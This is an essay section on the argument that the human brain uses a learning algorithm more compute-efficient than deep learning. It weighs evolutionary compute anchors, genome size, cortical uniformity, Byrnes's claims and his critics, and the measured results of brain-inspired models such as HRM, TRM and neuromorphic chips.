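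When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the best frontier model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent. By July, its successor had scored 30.16 per cent (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026). In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the game and controls what it can remember. On this harness, a model keeps only the notes it selects. With another harness, which let Astra keep its earlier reasoning and condense long records, its best score was 99.9 per cent.

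ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports that, on the second harness at its highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage on this measure. Given these results, ARC-AGI-3 can't be cited as proof that people learn new things from less experience than AI does.

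The score measures experience but not computation. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that models aren't penalised for internal reasoning, so they can reason for any length of time between moves. Astra's 62.7 per cent cost about $26,000 for 55 games, or about $475 a game. The human testers received about $13 for each game they attempted and $5 more if they finished it. These prices are a poor guide to FLOP, but they show that a player can take few actions and still cost a lot.

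Learning within a session also differs from training, because the model's weights stay fixed during a game. The model has a growing record of what it has seen and thought, and its attention mechanism uses that record to choose the next move. If nobody saves the record, the next session starts from the same weights with no trace of the game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows that the record matters, because an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, improved when it could retain its reasoning and condense long histories. With those changes, it solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

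Children learn in both ways, and what they learn in a session can last for life, so Astra is not a model of childhood. But it shows that quick learning in a new setting can result from long, compute-intensive training beforehand. The same might be true of people, with evolution in place of training.

### Evolution as pretraining

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much compute it would take to train an AI that transforms the economy, using several biological quantities as starting points. One of them, the evolution anchor, is her estimate of the total computation done in all nervous systems, from the first animals with neurons to modern humans.

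Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes her derivation. She assumed that the average ancestor did about as much computing as a nematode, a tiny worm, and that about 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time. Together they performed about 10²⁵ FLOP/s, which works out at 10⁴ for each animal. A billion years is about 10¹⁶ seconds, so

10²⁵ FLOP/s × 10¹⁶ s = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

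This is 200 trillion times Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train Grok 4. If all of it counts toward the brain's total, the compute a brain uses in its lifetime adds almost nothing, and the brain is no evidence that anyone can reach general intelligence with little compute.

Cotra's lifetime anchor starts from the computation in one human life, allows for human designs being less efficient than nature's, and comes to about 10²⁷ FLOP before a further upward adjustment. The lifetime and evolution anchors differ by fourteen orders of magnitude. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* traces the difference to an assumption about what produces intelligence. On the lifetime view, intelligence comes mostly from the rule by which a brain updates itself, while on the evolution view, most of the work was in finding that rule and the structure the brain starts with.

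There are good reasons not to count the full 10⁴¹ toward the human brain. On Cotra's own assumptions, nearly all of that computation went to controlling the movements of very small animals, and evolution was not directed at producing intelligence. Natural selection is also an inefficient way to search, because a lifetime of experience affects the next generation mainly through how many offspring the animal leaves. By contrast, engineers can test and discard an idea in an afternoon. However, the figure covers only nervous systems. Rerunning evolution on computers would also require simulating a world for the animals to live in, and it is unclear whether simple games would be enough or detailed physics would be needed.

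### What fits in a genome

The strongest reply to the objection concerns how much evolution could pass on, however much computation it did. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, which takes two bits to record:

3.1 × 10⁹ × 2 = 6.2 × 10⁹ bits ≈ 775 megabytes.

*Lost in translation* compares the genome's storage capacity to that of an old compact disc. The brain has at least 10¹⁴ synapses, so storing one bit for each would take about 16,000 times that capacity. The genome also has to specify the rest of the body, and much of it may do nothing, so only part of it is available for describing the brain. A language model with 49 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 98 gigabytes, more than 120 times the genome's capacity. The genome is therefore too small for a newborn to inherit a trained network as a stored list of weights.

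Counting synapses does exaggerate the problem, because wiring can follow rules. *Constructive connectomics* estimates that a naive table of every connection in a mouse's brain would need about 10 terabytes, but adds that such a table allows for far too many possible brains. Growing neurons follow chemical gradients, so a short set of instructions can specify an enormous number of connections. Learned knowledge is harder to compress. Growth rules couldn't encode the fact that "dog" is the English word for a dog, because the pairing is arbitrary and a child in Japan needs a different word. Byrnes's low guess for everything a person learns was ten gigabytes, which is 13 times the size of the genome.

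The neuroscientist Anthony Zador also starts from the genome's limited space, but his conclusion is much harder to reconcile with the second premise. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) argues that animals learn quickly because they are born with highly structured brain wiring, and that most of their behaviour doesn't come from clever learning algorithms. The wiring is too complex for the genome to list, so evolution had to compress it into a smaller set of instructions. Zador calls this constraint the genomic bottleneck, and he thinks AI researchers could use similar compression to build networks that learn rapidly.

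Innate behaviour can be elaborate. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, point out that a spider can build a web, and a whale can swim, soon after birth. They use artificial networks to study how a comparatively simple genome could produce the circuits for such behaviour. *Complex computation from developmental priors* also cites newly hatched turtles that head for the sea and human fetuses that recognise face-like shapes. So the small size of the genome doesn't prove that the brain begins as a blank slate with a good learning rule.

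Zador's case is weaker for the abilities that matter most here. People have been reading and writing for only a few thousand years and programming computers for less than a century, too little time for evolution to have built specialised circuits for these skills. Whatever lets a child learn them has to be fairly general, though it could still include innate structure that evolved for other purposes, such as a sense of what an object is or an interest in what other people are looking at.

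The genome calculation bounds how much evolution found, but it doesn't measure how hard that was to find. A ten-digit code is short, yet someone who has to guess it may need ten billion attempts. The genome's 775 megabytes also leave plenty of room for an algorithm. The code that defines and trains a transformer takes up well under a megabyte, so the genome could hold a learning rule of that length hundreds of times over. Evolution may have used most of its computation to find exactly the kind of method that, according to the argument from the brain, researchers could discover.

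Cotra's genome anchor is an estimate of the compute such a search would take. It assumes a model that runs at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s and has as many weights as the genome has bytes, about 7.5 × 10⁸. It also assumes that each training example lasts years, because it takes much of a life to see how useful a way of learning is. The median estimate is 3 × 10³³ FLOP, which is far below the evolution anchor but about six million times the compute used to train Grok 4. An example lasting five years takes 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the median estimate corresponds to about two billion such examples.

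Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design such a model. It would have to perform over ten million operations a second for every weight, whereas ordinary networks perform 1 to 100 per weight each time they run. She thought researchers would need to understand how the genome builds a brain, or invent something equally good without that understanding. She argued that if this were easy, someone would probably have done it already, because it would save so much compute. Her doubts apply to the third premise as well as the second, because researchers may not be able to work out the recipe for intelligence even if it is compact.

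### What evolution could hand down

The genome is large enough to specify the brain's architecture, including which types of cell to grow, roughly how many, and which regions to connect. It can also specify learning rules, which determine how a synapse changes after its neurons fire, and drives such as hunger, curiosity and a baby's interest in faces and voices, which affect what a child pays attention to and therefore what data it learns from. It can encode some particular behaviours too, if short instructions can produce the circuits. But it is too small to hold most of what an adult knows, and much of that knowledge depends on circumstances that were unpredictable when the genome evolved. People have to learn vocabulary, arithmetic, the layout of a city and the rules of chess from experience.

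The objection is therefore wrong if it means that children inherit something like a language model's trained weights. They learn that kind of knowledge themselves, from a modest number of words and with the computation a brain does in a lifetime. But evolution could still explain much of why they learn so quickly. If it mainly supplied one general learning rule, researchers might find an equivalent and gain most of the benefit at once. If it supplied thousands of separate biases, each suited to a particular kind of problem, researchers would have to rediscover them one by one or let a model learn them from data, which is roughly what training already does. A 775-megabyte genome is compatible with either possibility. The brain itself provides better evidence, especially how uniform the cortex is.

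## Whether an undiscovered learning algorithm explains human intelligence

The third premise is that the brain uses a learning method AI researchers have yet to find. The main evidence is that the cortex has much the same structure everywhere, even though different parts handle sight, speech and movement. In the June 2025 essay *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes argues that one learning algorithm runs throughout the cortex and accounts for most of human intelligence. He calls it a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and thinks language models don't have it.

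### The case from the cortex

Byrnes describes the cortex as about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of neurons. He thinks its connections start out more or less random and that it learns nearly everything it can do. An experiment on ferrets gives this view some support. Around 2000, Mriganka Sur's laboratory at MIT rerouted nerve fibres from the eyes of newborn ferrets so that visual signals reached the auditory cortex, which normally handles sound. The auditory cortex developed cells tuned to the angle of lines, as the visual cortex does, and the ferrets could see with it. Their sight was less sharp than normal, so the two regions were not fully interchangeable.

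Most neuroscientists agree that the brain has at least some specialisation, according to Scientific American's *Building Intelligent Machines Helps Us Learn How Our Brain Works*. This is compatible with Byrnes's view, because regions that receive different signals would learn different things even if they all learned in the same way.

His second argument works even if the cortex isn't uniform. The brain's design has to fit in a small genome, and evolution changed it little after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet humans invented farming, physics, computers and rockets without any modification to that design, and evolution can't have supplied a separate mechanism for each.

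Byrnes also points out that nobody can explain how the cortex works. Researchers have proposed dozens of conflicting theories about what its layers do. With a correct and complete theory, someone could write a program that sees, talks, reasons and invents, whereas the existing simulations are toy models with no practical use. He concludes that an important learning algorithm remains undiscovered.

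That conclusion doesn't follow from our ignorance of how the cortex works. Its method could be no better than the known ones, or even a rough biological version of something engineers already use. Byrnes therefore also needs examples of people learning things that no known algorithm could learn from the same experience. One of his examples is that a teenager learns to drive in about 30 hours, after 18 years of general experience. He says no existing algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then become a human-level driver after 30 hours at the wheel. If one could, he thinks, someone would have built a self-driving car that way, because it would have been far easier than what the car companies have done.

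### Why nobody has found it yet

One objection is that someone would already have found a far better method, given how much money it would make. Byrnes concedes that profitable technologies rarely make sudden leaps that could have come years earlier, but he lists some exceptions, including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025. He also compares the problem to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that remains unproved despite a $1 million prize. A long search also doesn't mean that the answer is complicated. Researchers were confused for decades about how to infer causes from data, until Judea Pearl and others supplied a simple framework.

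These examples show that a simple idea can stay hidden for a long time, but they give little evidence of how often this happens. Few people were trying to improve the suitcase, and nobody knows whether the Riemann hypothesis has a short proof. Byrnes himself says the search for the brain's algorithm has already taken decades and billions of dollars. One commenter on his essay sees no good reason to expect success in the next five or ten years if language models stall, since neuroscience is an old field and still hasn't found the algorithm.

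Another commenter replies that the experiments have only recently become affordable. A training run of 3 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a human lifetime's worth, now costs about $200,000 and might cost $30,000 in five years. Until recently, few researchers could have tested an idea at that scale, so their failure to find the method is weaker evidence against its existence than it seems. But this reply works only if showing that the method works takes a brain-sized run. Byrnes thinks that a single gaming GPU might be enough to train a human-level system. If so, thousands of people have had adequate hardware for years, and it is harder to explain why none of them has found the method.

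### Whether machine learning already has the method

Researchers may already have found most of the brain's learning algorithm without noticing. Beren Millidge, who has worked in both neuroscience and AI, wrote in *Composable latent spaces BCIs modular minds* (2023) that machine learning had "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". He argued that the cortex and AI models are both very large neural networks that learn without labelled answers, and that models now handle language and almost all the senses. He thought the field had built an artificial cortex but not an artificial subcortex (the structures beneath the cortex), which was probably not needed for most cognitive work.

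One of Byrnes's critics quotes this verdict and defers to it as expert opinion. It comes from a short passage in a post about the long-term future of AI and brain implants, and Millidge labels that post as much more speculative than his earlier ones. The passage compares what the two systems are like and what they can do, but not how much computation each needs to learn it.

Laboratory work supports a weaker version of the claim. In a model from the University of Oxford, the layers of the cortex learn by self-supervision, predicting some of their input from the rest. Language models learn in the same general way. At Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, Cowley and colleagues trained AI models to predict how neurons in a macaque's visual cortex respond to pictures, then compressed those models into a much smaller one. So a fairly small network can imitate part of the cortex of a monkey that has already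 learned to see, but this doesn't explain how the monkey learned.

The cortex's learning rule probably differs from AI's. Deep learning uses backpropagation, which traces an error back through every layer to work out how to adjust each weight. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, an essay from June 2026, says the brain almost certainly doesn't do this, but probably has nothing better either. Researchers have proposed several rules that living neurons could follow, and on current evidence none matches backpropagation for training large models on GPUs. But those rules are only guesses at what the brain does, so their results are weak evidence about the brain's actual rule.

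### Explaining human learning without a new algorithm

*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that known factors can explain why people learn from so little data, starting with prior knowledge. In an experiment it describes, Dubey and colleagues altered a simple video game so that familiar cues no longer helped. For example, they turned recognisable objects into plain blocks and hid which surfaces a player could stand on. When the researchers masked the main visual cues together, people took over 20 minutes to finish instead of under 2, and they explored almost at random. Removing the cues left an AI agent that had never relied on them largely unaffected. Much of people's speed in a new game therefore comes from what they already know. Byrnes can accept this, because his driving example gives the algorithm 18 years of experience first.

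The size of the brain may help as well, since a larger network needs less data to reach a given loss. The Chinchilla scaling law puts a number on this:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. When a developer divides compute well between size and data, the last two terms are about equal. An infinitely large model would remove the size term, so the data term could double without raising the loss. With β at about 0.37, the model would need about 6.5 times less data (2^(1/0.37)). A commenter on *Scaling hypothesis 2* likewise estimates that size could reduce the data needed by at most about one order of magnitude, against a gap of three to six. If the brain follows anything like this law, size explains only a small part of its data efficiency.

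A third factor is planning. Some AI systems learn to predict the consequences of their actions, then practise using those predictions. One such system, EfficientZero V2, beats the average human score on a set of Atari games after about two hours of play. According to the essay, there is a 60 per cent chance that a much larger version, perhaps with a few ordinary additions, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. Even on this view, a few ideas are still missing, but they will probably need more computation for each experience.

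Byrnes doubts that the brain learns quickly by simulating a lot of experience. A person who replays a memory or plays chess in their head stops attending to the world, so imagined practice takes up time that could have gone to real experience. When another commenter asked whether the brain might run much faster simulations unconsciously, Byrnes said he didn't find it plausible. If brains do learn this way, copying them would save data but not compute. Otherwise, they must learn more from each experience in some way that current methods can't.

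Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, suggests a possibility between these two in *Human-like Neural Nets By Catapulting*. He proposes that the brain differs from a language model mainly in how it is trained. On his account, the brain is a hugely oversized network that learns through large, noisy adjustments. It performs poorly until late in training and memorises little, but eventually generalises very well. He expects training networks this way to save both data and compute. If he is right, researchers could find something valuable by changing how they train ordinary networks, without first working out what the cortex does.

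### Parts outside the cortex

A commenter who has modelled the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help select actions, thinks they provide what AI is missing. In his view, the cortex seems to do much the same job as a transformer, building a large predictive model of the world, but language models have no equivalent of the areas below the cortex. If so, general intelligence would probably look like a language model with some parts added.

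One candidate for such a part is the brain's innate reward system, which makes people seek food, company and novelty. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone has suggested that these rewards may explain why people learn from so little data. Game-playing AI offers some evidence, because a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations helped the agent Agent57 pass the standard human benchmark on all 57 Atari games in a common test set. Byrnes studies reward design but doesn't think innate rewards account for most of the gap. He thinks the cortex is the remaining candidate, because he says AI researchers already know the other useful components, such as feedback loops and learning from reward, and use them where they help.

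Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues that a brain-like method and a language model could be combined. The brain learns less by imitation than a language model does, but he thinks even a brain-like system would do better after 10²⁶ FLOP of imitating the best human data. Byrnes expects that imitation to do harm, because it could interfere with other ways of learning. When Alice doesn't understand something Bob says, she asks what he means, and a module that made her repeat his words would make it harder for her to learn. The first version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, offers some support for Greenblatt's view because it began by imitating human games. Later versions became stronger without learning from any human games, so imitation may speed up the early stages without being necessary in the end.

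### A simple core or many mechanisms

The brain may have no core. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky described the mind as a society of smaller minds. *The Modular Mind* (2026) draws on this view to argue that general AI is unlikely to be a single uniform system. Even simple learning can involve several parts of the brain. An animal relies on its cerebellum to learn to blink at a tone that is followed by a puff of air. If there is a pause between the tone and the puff, it also needs the hippocampus and part of the frontal cortex. Learning to fear a tone depends on another structure, the amygdala.

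A more general version of this objection is that evolution probably built the brain's method from many innovations that were each useful alone, because natural selection keeps a change only if it helps more or less at once. One commenter supposes there were 20, which would easily fit in the genome. Researchers might then have to discover them one at a time, with a modest improvement from each. The commenter grants that one could be worth more than all the others combined.

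Another commenter replies that engineers needn't follow evolution's order. Steam engines developed through a series of cruder working machines, but someone who copies a modern engine part by part may have nothing that runs until the last part is in place. This is a fair point about copying a known design, and it would apply if neuroscientists could work out the brain's design by studying it. Researchers working by trial and error would be more likely to progress gradually, as evolution did, because they keep the changes that improve results.

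Greenblatt adds that a simple core may still take a long time to find. He thinks 30 pages would be enough to explain the core of a modern language model, yet the field took many years to develop it. Byrnes expects much faster progress once a brain-like method begins to work, but the method's simplicity doesn't guarantee that.

### What rival architectures show

Several newer network designs perform about as well as the transformer. A transformer compares each new token with all the earlier ones, which takes a lot of computation for long texts. Mamba, RWKV and xLSTM (a modern successor to the LSTM) instead keep a fixed-size summary and update it with every token. They need less computation for long texts but are worse at recalling exact details, so many developers now mix both kinds of layer.

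Recent comparisons have found only modest differences in how well these designs turn training compute into performance. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025), whose authors include the design's inventor, reported that xLSTMs reach a somewhat lower loss than transformers for the same compute. In *Kimi Linear* (2025), the Chinese company Moonshot AI tested a model with three fixed-summary layers for each attention layer, and estimated that it was 1.16 times as compute-efficient as a full-attention model.

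One of Byrnes's critics infers that all these designs share a bottleneck and that most gains come from scale. On this reading, the data sets the limit, because any good learner extracts about the same amount from a given text, and a cortex-like algorithm would do little better. Another commenter answers that the limit could equally come from the training approach. These networks differ in how they pass information between tokens, but developers use backpropagation to train all of them to predict the next token in similar text. If one of those choices wastes compute, changing the architecture would not reveal it.

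The evidence slightly favours the second reading. Kim and colleagues' ensembles got more out of the text through a change of recipe, which would be impossible if text alone set the limit. Architecture has also mattered before, when the transformer overtook the LSTM. Some of the parity between newer architectures and the transformer may be due to selection, because designers adjust a new architecture until it keeps up and rarely publicise one that falls behind. The newer designs do show that changing the architecture alone hasn't produced another large gain, but they don't test a different learning rule, which Byrnes expects the cortex to have.

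### Whether language models will get there anyway

Byrnes believes that language models will never reach general intelligence, whatever developers add to them. He thinks they get almost all their abilities by imitating human text, which lets them quickly reach the level of existing human knowledge but leaves it unclear how they could go much further. Developers now add reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) on problems whose answers a program can check. In *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (July 2026), Byrnes estimates that even if this stage took half the training compute, it might supply only 0.01 per cent of the information a model learns. A commenter objects that a little information can matter a great deal, since about 500 lines of code can specify a complete training method.

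Results from 2026 count against the simplest version of Byrnes's claim. He defines general intelligence by the ability to work out things one doesn't already know. The ARC-AGI-3 games test this ability, and GPT-6 Astra mastered nearly all of them once it could keep its earlier reasoning. Language models have also produced new mathematics, including a solution to the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart.

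Byrnes replies that mathematicians could quickly follow that solution using concepts they already had. He thinks a real test would be building a large new body of ideas, as mathematicians did over two centuries of number theory. He points out that AlphaZero, a later program by AlphaGo's developer, surpassed centuries of human knowledge of chess and Go in 72 hours of playing against itself. His test fairly describes something language models haven't done, but it's a much higher standard than general intelligence usually implies, and hardly any individual mathematician would meet it. Byrnes now says language models lack a kind of figuring things out that people can do, especially over long periods. He admits that he finds it hard to turn this into concrete predictions, which also makes it hard to disprove.

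His most concrete example is an AI system that writes a business plan, founds a company and grows it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help, and no system is publicly known to have done this. It would take years even for a very capable system, and companies need people to sign contracts and hold bank accounts, so the fact that none has done it yet is only weak evidence of a permanent limit. No one has shown a general learner picking up driving in the way he describes, either. He also cites deaf children in Nicaragua who created a sign language with its own grammar, although nobody had taught them one. A model trained on human text can't be tested this way because it has already seen grammar.

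Byrnes could be wrong about all this and still be right about efficiency, because language models might reach general intelligence but need far more compute than a brain-like method. He estimates that such a method could train a human-level system with 1,000 times less compute than GPT-4, or about 2 × 10²² FLOP. He says he bases this mainly on how much computation he thinks the brain does, so the estimate doesn't depend on language models falling short. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* predicts that training will need at least 1,000 times more compute than the best consumer GPU can supply.

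If language models succeed, that would still change how much the discovery matters in practice. They might find the new method themselves, in which case it would arrive in a world that already had very capable AI. Byrnes doubts that they will, and cares mainly about what happens after the discovery, whoever makes it.

### Researchers looking for another method

Several leading researchers share Byrnes's belief that something is missing, but they disagree about what. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that language models learn to say what a person would say and have no goals in the world by which to judge their actions. He wants AI that learns continually from the results of its actions. He thinks understanding a squirrel would take us most of the way to understanding human intelligence, because language is a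 thin layer on top.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta to found a company. He wants to build systems that understand the physical world, have lasting memory, and can reason and plan. In the approach he favours, a system learns from video and other sensory data by predicting an abstract summary of what comes next. He argues that predicting every pixel wastes effort on unpredictable details.

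Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, comes closest to the argument from the brain. He told Patel in November 2025 that AI models generalise dramatically worse than people do. Evolution might explain why people are good at seeing and moving, but he takes their ability to learn mathematics and programming well as a sign that the brain has better machine learning. He said he had ideas about how that learning works but couldn't discuss them freely. He also said neurons might do more computation than researchers think, which would make the brain's way of learning harder to reproduce and reduce the compute saved by copying it.

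## Brain-inspired systems built so far and how they performed

Researchers have built AI systems that copy features of the brain, and have reported very large efficiency gains from some of them. These systems are the best available evidence on the second half of the third premise, that a brain-like method would run well on ordinary chips. Most of them do run on ordinary chips. But the best-studied gains came mainly from parts that have little to do with the brain, and the largest savings are in energy or running time, which wouldn't reduce the compute needed for training.

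### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence released in June 2025, attracted the most attention of these systems. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025, *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*) based it on three ideas from the brain: higher regions of the cortex build on the work of lower ones, the higher regions change more slowly, and signals loop back so that the brain can refine a first impression.

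HRM has two small transformer networks, one fast and one slow. The fast network updates its state several times, then the slow network uses the result to update its own state once, which gives the fast network a new starting point. After a few of these cycles, HRM produces its answer from the slow network's state. It can repeat the whole procedure up to 16 times in what is called the outer loop, with each attempt starting from the state where the last one ended. During training, the weights change after every attempt.

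Wang and colleagues reported that HRM, with only 27 million weights and about 1,000 training examples, scored 40.3 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, a predecessor of the puzzle games described earlier. Each task shows two or three pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and gets two tries at applying it to a new grid. OpenAI's o3-mini-high, a far larger model, scored 34.5 per cent. HRM also solved 55 per cent of very hard Sudokus and 74.5 per cent of large mazes, while the language models tested solved none. An ordinary transformer of HRM's size, trained on the same examples, scored 21 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and solved none of the Sudokus or mazes.

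### What produced HRM's score

ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports an independent check that roughly confirmed the headline result. HRM scored 32 per cent on 100 hidden tasks, which ARC Prize called impressive for such a small model. It scored 2 per cent on the harder ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize then looked for the cause of the headline result by ablation, which means removing or replacing one part of a system at a time and measuring how much the score changes.

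When ARC Prize replaced HRM's fast and slow networks with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept everything else, the score fell by only about 5 percentage points. The transformer was untuned and HRM used more compute, so even this difference may exaggerate the hierarchy's value. The number of attempts in the outer loop mattered far more. Going from one to two added 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled the score. Most of the benefit came during training. A model trained with up to 16 attempts scored over 15 points higher than one trained with a single attempt, even when both had only one attempt at the test.

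This probably explains why the transformer in the original paper did so badly. It scored 21 per cent, close to the 19 per cent that HRM scored without the outer loop.

HRM also trained on more data than the figure of 1,000 examples suggests. Wang and colleagues started with 960 tasks and made about 1,000 altered copies of each by rotating, flipping or recolouring the grids, so HRM saw nearly a million versions. The 960 included the worked examples, but not the answers, from the 400 tasks in the test. HRM scored 41 per cent with the full set, and still scored 31 per cent when ARC Prize trained it on those 400 alone. Most of its performance therefore came from training on the tasks it was tested on.

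HRM needs that practice because its input contains only the new grid and a label for the task, not the task's worked examples. It has to learn during training which rule belongs to which label. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports that HRM's successor scores zero if the label is blank or wrong. A person or a language model can read the examples of an unfamiliar task and attempt it at once, whereas HRM needs another round of training. Its score is therefore weak evidence of an ability to learn quickly from few examples, the human ability that the argument from the brain relies on.

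Wang and colleagues also found a resemblance to the mouse brain. After training, activity in HRM's slow network varied along about three times as many dimensions as activity in its fast one, and the equivalent ratio in the mouse cortex is about 2.25. They say this is only a correlation. A plain transformer did nearly as well in the same training setup, so the resemblance probably isn't what makes HRM work.

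### A smaller model without the biology

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) keeps HRM's repeated refinement but does not justify the design by comparison with the brain. Its Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) has a single two-layer network that alternately revises working notes and a proposed answer. With 7 million weights, about a quarter as many as HRM, TRM scored 44.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2.

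Ablations on Sudoku show that TRM was less accurate when it used HRM's biologically motivated training method. HRM sends the training signal back through only the last step of each network, partly because the brain is unlikely to trace an error through a long history of its own activity. TRM sends the signal back through a full cycle of revisions. It solved 87.4 per cent of the puzzles this way, but 56.5 per cent with HRM's method. Using two separate networks, as HRM does, lowered TRM's score to 82.4 per cent.

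HRM's hierarchy may still have some value. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, found that a recurrent transformer with one state solved slightly more Sudokus than HRM, while models that didn't refine their answers did much worse. But TRM's score fell to 71.9 per cent when Jolicoeur-Martineau merged its notes and its answer into one state. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, offer a possible way to reconcile these results with a single-state model in which some parts change faster than others. It solved 91.2 per cent of the Sudokus, against 81.9 per cent when every part changed at the same speed. Different timescales, one of the three ideas that HRM took from the brain, therefore seem to help on this task. However, AI researchers have used networks with several timescales for years, and a nine-point improvement on Sudoku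 is far from a thousandfold saving in compute.

TRM is also less frugal than its size suggests, because it uses the same few weights over and over. Jolicoeur-Martineau trained it on the ARC tasks for around three days on four H100 GPUs. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, the upper limit is

4 × 2.6 × 10⁵ s × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s ≈ 10²¹ FLOP.

If the chips reached a third of that speed, the total was about 3.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, nearly three times what it takes to train a language model of one billion weights on 20 billion tokens. This is a tiny fraction of a frontier model's training compute, but a frontier model can do much more than solve grid puzzles. Some frontier models were also better at the puzzles by then. In Jolicoeur-Martineau's own table, Grok 4 scores 66.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-1.

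These models are very narrow. *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that HRM, trained on ordinary 9-by-9 Sudokus, solved 63.5 per cent of that size but none of the much easier 4-by-4 ones. According to *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026), HRM settles on the first stable state it reaches, which may correspond to a wrong answer. The version of TRM that does best on Sudoku scores zero on mazes. TRM also got worse when Jolicoeur-Martineau doubled its layers, probably because it memorised its small training set, so a larger version would not necessarily be more capable.

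### Spikes and Hebbian synapses in language models

Other groups have put brain-like features, such as spiking, into language models. Each unit in an ordinary network passes on a number at every step, whereas a spiking unit accumulates its inputs and sends a signal only when the total crosses a threshold, so most units are inactive at any moment. Because a spike is either present or absent, a chip can add the weight or skip it instead of multiplying the weight by the signal.

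*SpikingBrain* (Pan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to language models with 7 billion and 76 billion weights, running on chips from the Chinese company MetaX. Its successor paper, *SpikingBrain2.0* (2026), reports that the smaller of these models began its reply over 100 times sooner when the input was 4 million tokens long, and that spiking could reduce the energy used for arithmetic more than 40-fold.

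Neither figure is a saving in training compute. The speed-up probably has little to do with spikes. On 4 million tokens, a standard transformer's attention makes about 8 trillion comparisons. The smaller SpikingBrain model uses a form of attention whose computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text, so its advantage should shrink on shorter inputs. The energy saving is theoretical. Pan and colleagues calculated it from the energy each kind of operation uses, and achieving it would require a chip that saves energy when units are silent. They also made their models by converting existing language models, so a full count of the training compute has to include the compute used to train those.

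Pathway, a Polish-American start-up, borrowed a different feature of the brain for the model it introduced in *The Dragon Hatchling* (2025). The model follows a Hebbian rule, which strengthens the connection between two neurons when they fire at about the same time. It therefore stores what it has just read in the strength of its connections. Albergotti (2025), in *New AI research claims to be getting closer to modeling human brain*, explains that the core of the model stays fixed after training, as in an ordinary language model, and only another part changes during use. The Hebbian rule thus gives the model a kind of working memory but doesn't replace the usual training.

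Pathway compared its Dragon Hatchling model with transformers more fairly than HRM was compared with large language models. The Decoder's *A new language model design draws inspiration from the structure of the human brain* reports that Pathway gave both designs the same data, training time and number of weights, which ranged from 10 million to 1 billion. Dragon Hatchling learned somewhat faster per token, especially in translation, and one version predicted text about as accurately as the transformers at every size.

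This suggests that any gain in compute efficiency was small. Under Gundlach and colleagues' scaling law, a tenfold gain would have removed about 19 per cent of the loss above the floor, which should have been easy to see. This comparison is rough because their exponent comes from a different dataset. Only about 5 per cent of Dragon Hatchling's units are active at once, but this saves little computation on a GPU unless the GPU can skip the inactive ones. Albergotti noted in October 2025 that nobody had yet proved the method at scale.

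None of these systems tests the unknown learning rule that Byrnes expects to find in the cortex. HRM and TRM learn by backpropagation, though HRM truncates it. SpikingBrain starts from language models that other developers trained in the usual way, and Dragon Hatchling's Hebbian rule governs only part of the model. Their modest results are therefore weak evidence against his view, but they show that adding a feature of the brain to a standard network doesn't automatically make it as efficient as the brain.

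### Chips that copy neurons

Neuromorphic chips have produced the largest measured savings, but these are energy savings on small tasks. Their artificial synapses both store the weights and do the computation, which saves the energy a GPU spends fetching weights from memory. Their artificial neurons are active only when they have a signal to send.

Science News' *More brainlike computers could change AI for the better* describes tests of BrainScaleS-2, a research chip with 512 artificial neurons and up to 212,000 synapses. Mihai Petrovici of the University of Bern and his colleagues trained a spiking network to play the video game Pong. The chip used a thousandth of the energy that a conventional processor needed to simulate the same network, so the saving came from the hardware. However, simulating spikes on a general-purpose processor is a weak baseline, because hardly anyone runs AI that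 way.

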